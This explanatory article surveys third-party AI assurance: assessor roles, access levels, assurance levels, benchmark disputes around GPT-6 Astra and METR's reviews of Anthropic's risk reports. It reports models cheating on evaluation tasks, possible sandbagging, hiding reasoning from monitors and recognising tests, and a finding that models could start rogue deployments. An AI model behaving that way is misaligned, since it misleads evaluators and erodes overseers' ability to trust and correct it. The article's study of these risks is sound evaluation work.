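# Third-party AI assurance providers and how they differ in expertise and access

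## What third-party assurance is and which bodies provide it

Assurance of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means gathering and judging evidence for a claim about the system or its developer, so that other people can rely on the result. Many of the most important claims come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These claims concern what a model can do, how well the company guards it and whether the company follows its own safety rules. Buyers, insurers, regulators and the public can rarely check such claims themselves, because much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret.

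Developers carry out first-party checks on their own work. Customers or deployers, who have a stake in the purchase, carry out second-party checks. A third party did not build the system and is not buying or deploying it. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), developers, deployers and third-party providers all conduct assurance, and independent firms make up a fairly small part of a British market of more than 524 companies.

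Definitions of "third party" differ. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) uses the term for people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include another department of the same company, though the paper contrasts its method with internal checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) excludes internal audit departments as too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own.

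The meaning of "audit" varies more. Kim and colleagues, borrowing from accounting, limit it to examining a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and use "assurance" for work that also examines how people built the system. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, for work that can cover the whole company. Most of the literature fits a simple distinction in which an evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, while an audit uses non-public evidence to check claims or practices against stated criteria. Both are forms of assurance, and any third party that provides it is called an "assessor".

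### Six kinds of assessor

The field has no agreed way to classify providers. Brundage and colleagues list candidates by type of organisation: specialist AI assessment companies and non-profits, law firms, accounting firms, government bodies, and penetration-testing firms, which attack a client's computer systems with permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts assessments by function. "Confirmation" checks how the developer ran its own tests and whether the conclusions follow. "Robustness" work applies the assessor's own methods, including attacks on safeguards. "Supplementation" provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Supplementation is barely assurance, because a virologist who designs a test for a developer's internal use may greatly improve the test without giving outsiders anything to rely on.

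Dividing assessors by the question they answer is more useful for comparing expertise and access, and it gives six roles. Technical evaluators measure what models can do and how they tend to behave. Domain specialists, such as biologists, judge whether a model's knowledge would make a practical difference to someone using it. Security testers try to break in. Governance reviewers read records and interview staff to learn whether a company followed its own rules. Inspection and certification bodies check a particular product or process against requirements, or formally state that a product or management system meets a standard. Academic evaluators study, among other things, whether the tests measure what people think they measure.

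One organisation may fill several of these roles. METR, a non-profit, evaluates how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and has also reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests both dangerous capabilities and the safeguards meant to contain them. Brundage and colleagues propose that when one body can't cover every area, a lead auditor should hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit.

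### Six claims about one release

Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Larch. The company announces that Larch scores 80% on a programming benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) and gives no meaningful help with dangerous virology. It says criminal groups could not steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A thief who had the weights could run Larch without safeguards. The company also says it followed its frontier safety framework, its published rules for when a model counts as dangerous and what protection it then needs. Finally, it claims that the live product runs the same safeguards that testers examined, and that the company's test methods are sound.

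| Claim | Assessor | Expertise | Least access that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Technical evaluator | Running and scoring tests, statistics | Outputs from the exact version and settings behind the score |
| No meaningful help with dangerous virology | Domain specialist, working with a technical evaluator | Virology, laboratory practice, drawing out a model's full ability | Outputs from a version that does not refuse, with blocking filters off |
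| Weights safe from criminal groups | Security tester | Network intrusion, insider threats, physical security | Permission to attack the systems that hold the weights, plus documents, staff and premises |
| Company followed its framework | Governance reviewer | Audit, risk management, knowledge of the framework | Decision records and staff interviews |
| Live product runs the tested safeguards | Inspection body | Software configuration and monitoring | Production settings and logs, plus queries to the live product |
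| Test methods are sound | Academic evaluator | Measurement, statistics, the subject of the test | Test questions, prompts, scoring rules and full results |

Outputs from the public product may not be enough to check the virology claim. If Larch refuses a question about a pathogen, the refusal doesn't show whether the model could answer it, and someone may later find a way round the refusal. The specialist therefore needs a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that teaches a model to refuse. A reviewer may also need to check what the test measures, such as whether questions about pathogens test for the ability to make a weapon or only for general microbiology, an example given by the Frontier Model Forum. Deciding what counts as "meaningful" means judging how much further someone gets with Larch than with textbooks and a search engine.

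Larch's answers hardly matter when assessing the security of the weights. A company can run a well-defended public service while leaving its training systems or weight storage exposed, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call boundary mismatch. One successful break-in also refutes the claim that the weights are secure, while a failed attempt supports it only to the extent that the testers matched the criminals in skill, time and money.

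A governance reviewer could do the whole job without sending Larch any questions. The reviewer would read release checklists and escalation logs to see what the company recorded, then interview staff to find out whether they work that way in practice.

The claim about the live product is easy to overlook because the model itself may not have changed. Brundage and colleagues call it configuration drift when a company alters the standing instructions, loosens a filter or connects a new tool after the tests. The earlier result may still be correct for the tested version but misleading about the product. An academic can spot a badly designed test by reading the methods, but errors in running it may show up only on a rerun, which requires access to a nearly identical model.

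Even six favourable findings would leave gaps. The company might be using a more capable model internally, with wider permissions than Larch and no outside testing. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a sound finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole, which they call an abstraction error.

### What an assessor can see

With black-box access, an assessor sends the model inputs and reads the outputs, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program query another. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the assessor inspect the model's weights and its activations, which are the values it computes while processing an input.

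Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe what evaluators gain from each level of access. Probabilities give a more precise estimate from fewer runs. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Activations may help reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. This access also carries risks for the developer. An evaluator might work out a model's size and architecture from its probabilities, and deeper access makes it easier to reconstruct the weights. Working on the developer's premises, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, reduces that risk.

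Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can help an evaluator tell a refusal or feigned failure from real inability. Charnock and colleagues classify access to these traces as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. Readers therefore learn rather little from an assessor's report of "grey-box access" unless they can also see a list of what that access covered.

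Assessors can also use evidence from outside the model. Documents include training records, incident reports, board minutes and managers' emails approving a release. Staff can explain how a procedure works day to day. On a site visit, an assessor can watch a process from start to finish, examine physical security, or read papers that the company will not send out.

All of these are less useful when evaluators have little time. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

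The code also calls for "appropriate" access to models and information without spelling out what that is. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to fill the gap, and matched each to a standard named in the code:

- AL1, matched to "best practice", combines black-box access with limited information. Evaluators get reasoning traces, helpful-only versions, versions saved at various points in training, and the ability to switch safety filters off. They also see the system's standing instructions, an outline of the training data, the company's assertions about its own test results and some detail on safeguards.
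- AL2, matched to "the state of the art", adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model selects its words and the responses of the safety filters. The developer also describes its own evaluation methods in detail.
- AL3, matched to "more innovative" methods, opens activations and the rest of the model's internals, along with full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data and more than 20 business days to study it all.

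The matching is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation of the code, and they caution that following "best practice" does not guarantee compliance. Even AL1, the lowest level, includes the full 20 business days, far more than the week allowed for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They consider AL2 clearly feasible, but the precedents they cite come from separate arrangements, one that included fine-tuning and another that included probabilities. For AL3, they knew of no case, as of January 2026, in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

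### The AI Assurance Levels

An access level describes what an assessor could see, but not how far anyone should trust the conclusion. To describe that trust, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), also in January 2026. The levels differ mainly in what the auditor still has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates, given below, as loose and very uncertain.

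| Level | Typical length | What auditors take on trust | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the areas they sampled are representative, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
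| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That no one has a wholly new way to evade detection or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors would test Larch for a few weeks, read an overview of its safeguards and interview key staff about who reports to whom. They might report finding no evidence, in that time and with that access, that Larch reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. They could not tell whether the company did what its paperwork said.

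An AAL-2 team would rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read its decision records, and check that the model under test was the one customers were using. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it could still miss a hidden training run. At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company must pay them. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and its findings should hold even if the company cheats at every opportunity.

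Brundage and colleagues put the best practice of the time at AAL-1, the lowest level on their scale, because even the deepest engagements they knew of left much to be taken on trust. These involved testing through an API, some reasoning traces and helpful-only versions, a limited set of internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company on specific points. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, and concede that work this brief would not qualify as an audit in some other fields. Several METR employees are co-authors of the paper, so its rating of METR's work is not disinterested, although it is the lowest rating available.

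The obstacles to the upper levels are partly technical. AAL-3 depends on compute accounting, reconciling a company's use of computing power with its declared activities so that no large training run goes undetected. Brundage and colleagues describe this as hard to do well. AAL-3 also calls for automatic detection of changes in a model's behaviour, and for a way to give outsiders access to the weights without leaking them. One candidate is the secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip where an evaluator and a developer can run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried this with the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. AAL-4 would need tamper-evident logs across a company's infrastructure, proof from the hardware of what it ran, and even the destruction of sample chips to check for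 tampering.

Another obstacle is organisational, because a company would have to let in several audit teams for years and allow them to follow any lead. The dates in the table assume heavy investment starting soon after January 2026, and are better treated as targets than as forecasts.

### Practice at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues also surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025. They used published sources where possible and their own experience elsewhere, so the survey is closer to informed testimony than to a count. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Those who could test a model before launch seldom got it more than a few weeks ahead, and sometimes had only days. Tight query limits slowed their work, and some developers changed a model during testing, which invalidated the earlier results. Companies often declined to promise that they would not train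 on the test material, and such training could spoil the test for later models.

Developers and evaluators signed individual, confidential contracts, so outsiders learned little about the terms. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them. Evaluators depended on the developer's goodwill for future access, which gave them a reason to soften unfavorable findings even if nobody asked them to.

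Coverage was uneven too. Assessors mostly tested models for dangerous capabilities and, increasingly, for tendencies such as deception. They examined safeguards and companies' internal controls much less often, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Ordinary corporate security audits were well established, but checks on the protection of model weights were far less developed. Larch's developer could have found someone to check its benchmark score or virology claim fairly easily, but would have struggled to find anyone with a record of verifying that developers had followed their frameworks.

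Brundage and colleagues guess that the specialist non-profits and government institutes had a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI, including more than 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute. The UK government estimates that Britain's whole AI assurance sector employs about 12,500 people, but few of them are likely to have worked much with unreleased frontier models.

Some providers have since gained deeper access. METR, for example, has worked inside Anthropic as an embedded assessor, meaning an outsider with access to the company's internal systems or staff.

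## Benchmark organisations and the testing of GPT-6 Astra

Benchmark organisations need far less access than an embedded assessor. They write a set of problems, give them to a model and count the correct answers, so they mainly need to be able to run the model. Epoch AI, a US non-profit that measures AI capabilities, has sometimes needed only the access an ordinary subscriber gets. When timeouts interrupted its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch ran the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, according to its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

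OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. It announced near-perfect scores on two well-known tests, ARC-AGI-3 from the ARC Prize Foundation and FrontierMath Tier 4 from Epoch.

### How a benchmark organisation works

Benchmark organisations first have to write problems that no model has seen. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch paid mathematicians up to $1,000 per problem. It collected the problems over Signal, a secure messaging app, to keep them out of training data taken from the internet, according to the Financial Times' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*.

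A model that has trained on a benchmark's answers can score well from memory. Benchmark organisations therefore keep a held-out set of tasks and hide the tasks, or at least the solutions, from developers. ARC Prize, also a non-profit, publishes some of its tasks for practice and keeps others, which only a few trusted parties can see, for its own competition. It tests commercial models on a third, "semi-private" set, which isn't fully private because the tasks have to be sent to outside servers. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to keep these tasks, but accepts that some may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also monitors the gap between a model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks, since a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private ones have leaked.

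The organisation then runs the model on a fixed budget, because a larger budget often raises the score. First Proof (2026), a project that sets research mathematics problems for AI systems, tested Astra in October 2026. Astra on its own solved seven of ten problems for $36, while a system that an academic team had built around Astra solved nine for $1,888. On FrontierMath, a model can reason and run code for up to 660,000 tokens (fragments of words) before it must submit a short program that returns its answer. Each answer receives one point or none.

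ARC Prize's rules require it to publish a result within 30 days of a model's public release, and sponsors can't delay publication further. AI companies are among its donors, but it discloses all donations. Staff with a personal interest in a company stay out of decisions about testing it. Three outside professors review the methods, but not each result.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with that baseline, so a model that finishes every level only after a lot of trial and error would score poorly.

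A language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI had criticised the official harness five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that retained the reasoning and another, called compaction,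 that summarised a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness uses the same two features. The table gives Astra's score and the cost of the run, to the nearest thousand dollars, at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

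| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

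Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra at the lowest setting in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at the highest setting in the Standard harness by 34 points. The table also shows that, in the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so it is hard to tell whether that was chance. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, but all 12 runs cost more, and ARC Prize gives no reason for the exception.

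The 62.7% is the figure to use when comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, so Astra's improvement was very large even without OpenAI's memory features. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote saying that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. That comparison credits the model with gains that came partly from the harness. Other models can also gain from a different harness. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

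The 99.9% score supports the narrower claim that Astra can play these games almost perfectly when it has the memory features OpenAI designed for it. OpenAI reasonably argues that this setup is closer to real use, since developers can turn on the same features. ARC Prize also used the Provider Adapter for its comparison with people, in which Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

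Neither figure shows that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 and its errors

FrontierMath depends on an answer key that turned out to have many mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

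When a benchmark's answer key contains errors, models can lose marks for correct answers. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from a digital agency, reports that correcting the benchmark raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly intact. The old version had therefore ranked the models fairly well while understating how much mathematics they could do.

Two of the 43 problems are public and don't count towards the score. Each of the other 41 is worth 2.4 percentage points, so Astra's reported 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers. With so few problems, a small change in the number solved can look large. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had gone from 87.8% (36 problems) to 78% (32) and then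 to 83% (34). OpenAI's table now shows 87.8% again. When GPT-5 Pro took the Tier 4 record by one problem, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* described the lead as not statistically significant.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, thought late changes were normal but wanted companies to say what had changed. Epoch AI already does this for its own test. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that, after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, Epoch named the affected models and adjusted their scores.

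On 12 September the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that every problem has been solved at least once by some AI. This is a lower bar than one model solving them all in one run. Saturation also means that Tier 4 can hardly distinguish Astra from a better model.

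In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 harder problems that mathematicians had not solved, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them (3%). The design avoids two weaknesses of the older test. Nobody can leak the solution to an unsolved problem, and a program called Lean checks each proof, so errors in an answer key can't affect the result.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

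In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The public learned the same day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. An Epoch contractor then complained in a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier.

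Epoch AI set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems, and all the solutions except those to a 50-problem held-out set that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, and it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

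Epoch, which wrote the test, said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept its word, access to them could still help, because a developer can use a test to choose between versions of a model without training on it. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the o3 score accurately, but nobody outside OpenAI had yet verified it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as writing that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model" on the held-out set.

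Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and it now discloses OpenAI's role alongside its results. It also changed OpenAI's access for Tier 4, giving the company 28 of the 48 scored problems with their solutions and withholding the other 20.

If leaked answers had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on those problems in Tier 4, solving 25% of them and 55% of the held-out ones. In the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison suggests there was no large leak but could easily miss a small one.

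Astra's result is harder to attribute to leaked answers. Even if all seven problems removed in June came from the held-out set, 13 would remain, and Astra missed only one problem in the whole tier, so it solved at least 12 held-out problems. This assumes that Epoch has not shared the held-out problems since. OpenAI says only that it ran its GPT evaluations in its research environment or through its API, so Epoch's role in the 97.6% score is unclear.

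### Commercial benchmark firms

Companies such as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis run benchmarks as a business, and price matters more in their results. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September that Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and cost about 40% as much per task. A buyer may find this cost comparison more useful than a score on puzzle games.

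Combined scores also depend heavily on which tests go into them. On the version of the index that OpenAI quoted at launch, Astra scored 61.2, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.9 and well behind Fable 5.1's 65.7. Artificial Analysis then revised the index, adding harder tasks and more private test sets to prevent gaming. By 9 September, Astra was level with Fable 5.1 and six points ahead of Sol. The revision may well have improved the index, but a customer deciding whether to upgrade from Sol to Astra could have reached opposite conclusions within a week.

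### Safeguards and the company behind the model

OpenAI switched off Astra's production safeguards for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and reported a score of 100%. It says the released version refuses to write such attacks. The score indicates what the model can do without safeguards, which makes the refusals more important, but someone has to try to get past them to learn how well they work. ChatGPT's own instructions and tools may also change the result.

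Running a model reveals even less about its developer. ARC Prize could not read the reasoning that its Provider Adapter harness carried from one move to the next, let alone OpenAI's internal records. OpenAI says Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and therefore needs stronger safeguards. A governance reviewer would need to assess whether OpenAI had those safeguards in place when the framework required them.

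## A technical evaluator inside a developer, METR at Anthropic

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, built its reputation on a test that needs little more access than a benchmark does. Between August 2025 and October 2026, its staff went from reading one of Anthropic's draft reports to working in the company's offices. Their access grew at each stage, but their readers did not always get more information as a result.

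### The 50% time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. It finds out how long human experts need for each task in a large set, mostly software tasks, and then gives the same tasks to the model. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the shortest tasks in the original set were small steps that take a software developer one to 30 seconds, and the longest were research problems that can take experts eight hours. Models fail more often as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

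To find that point, METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply a b of about 0.6, which makes the curve very shallow. By the same formula, Opus 4.5 would still finish about 30% of tasks that take an expert 20 hours. On a curve this shallow, a modest change in the success rate on long tasks can move the 50% horizon by many hours.

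Cheating can cause such a change. A model cheats when it gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring or the setup instead of doing the work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found 19 cheating runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5 while measuring time horizons, although it did not use identical procedures to look for cheating in the two models.

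METR could count runs in which a model cheated as failures, count them as successes or leave them out, but none of these choices is clearly right. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. If METR leaves the run out, it assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. Even with better access, someone has to judge from the transcripts which shortcuts were cheating before METR can choose.

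A time horizon also doesn't measure whether a model would misuse its abilities inside the company that built it, or whether anyone there would notice. Anthropic makes claims about both in its risk reports.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its first report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, but not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its case rested mainly on claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

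METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not passed a threshold for autonomy. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so it could compare their accounts with those answers. It had completed only one interview by publication, and that employee's account matched Anthropic's answers fairly well.

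The checklist did expose a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because people who monitor the model rely on reading its reasoning, and a model punished in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. METR would probably not have discovered the problem by querying the model.

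METR graded each major claim on the evidence, the reasoning and its own agreement. It reserved the grade "critical" for problems severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the conclusion, and found none. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals "instinctively", without stating them in its chain of thought. METR thought this was unlikely in a model this limited and agreed that the risk was low. METR raised 17 minor and six significant issues in an earlier draft of its review. These fell to nine minor and three significant issues in the published version, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

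METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into newer models. Because of that gap, and because METR had only one interview, a company determined to mislead it could probably have done so.

In its next review, which covered the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR asked more than two dozen questions and read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February 2026. Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues in response. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers could see what its criticism had changed.

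METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with the argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, and METR marked its agreement with this as "uncertain". METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how that affected the model's behaviour. In METR's own results on one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably more than twice as often as Opus 4.5, although METR cautioned that the comparison was not rigorous.

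A staff survey was another weak point. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

In a private answer to METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

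Anthropic had the right to veto publication of this review but did not use it. The only redaction was one minor point, which METR reworded to reveal less about the model's training. METR was also free to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim in its February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development (R&D) in any field. The argument relied on a small staff survey with crude answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because its own evaluations pointed the same way and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated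 a key field. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* kept the same verdict on the evidence. An assessor without its own test results would have found it much harder to conclude that Anthropic was probably right but had not shown it.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In those reviews METR responded to arguments that Anthropic had chosen to make. METR explained in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it also wanted to ask its own questions and to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. The first result was its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March.

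The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the confidential material METR wanted to publish. METR combined the results into one public report about means (what harm AI agents could do inside a developer), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get away with it). As summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the main conclusion was that models at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", in which they would pursue their own goals.

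None of the companies had the right to approve the final publication, which METR called a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. However, METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that a company could leave silently at any point before approving its own confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked its private report and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR did not flag every case.

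### Employee-level access

Until October 2026, METR mostly had to know what to ask for, and Anthropic decided what to send. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This access lets them find documents that nobody at Anthropic would have thought to send them.

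METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The lack of access to architecture may limit its conclusions. On its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do an unusually large amount of computation between visible pieces of text. A model that did could plan without writing the plan down, so its chain of thought would reveal less. An assessor who can't see the architecture may have to rely on the company's answer.

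Anthropic has reason to worry about leaks, because every outside body that holds its secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models in March. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither incident gave anyone sensitive information.

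The publication terms are much better for METR than the March terms. Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. The new terms followed hard bargaining. Earlier in the week of the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before the announcement, METR called on developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

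METR is the only evaluator with this much access. CNA describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | What the evaluator may see | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
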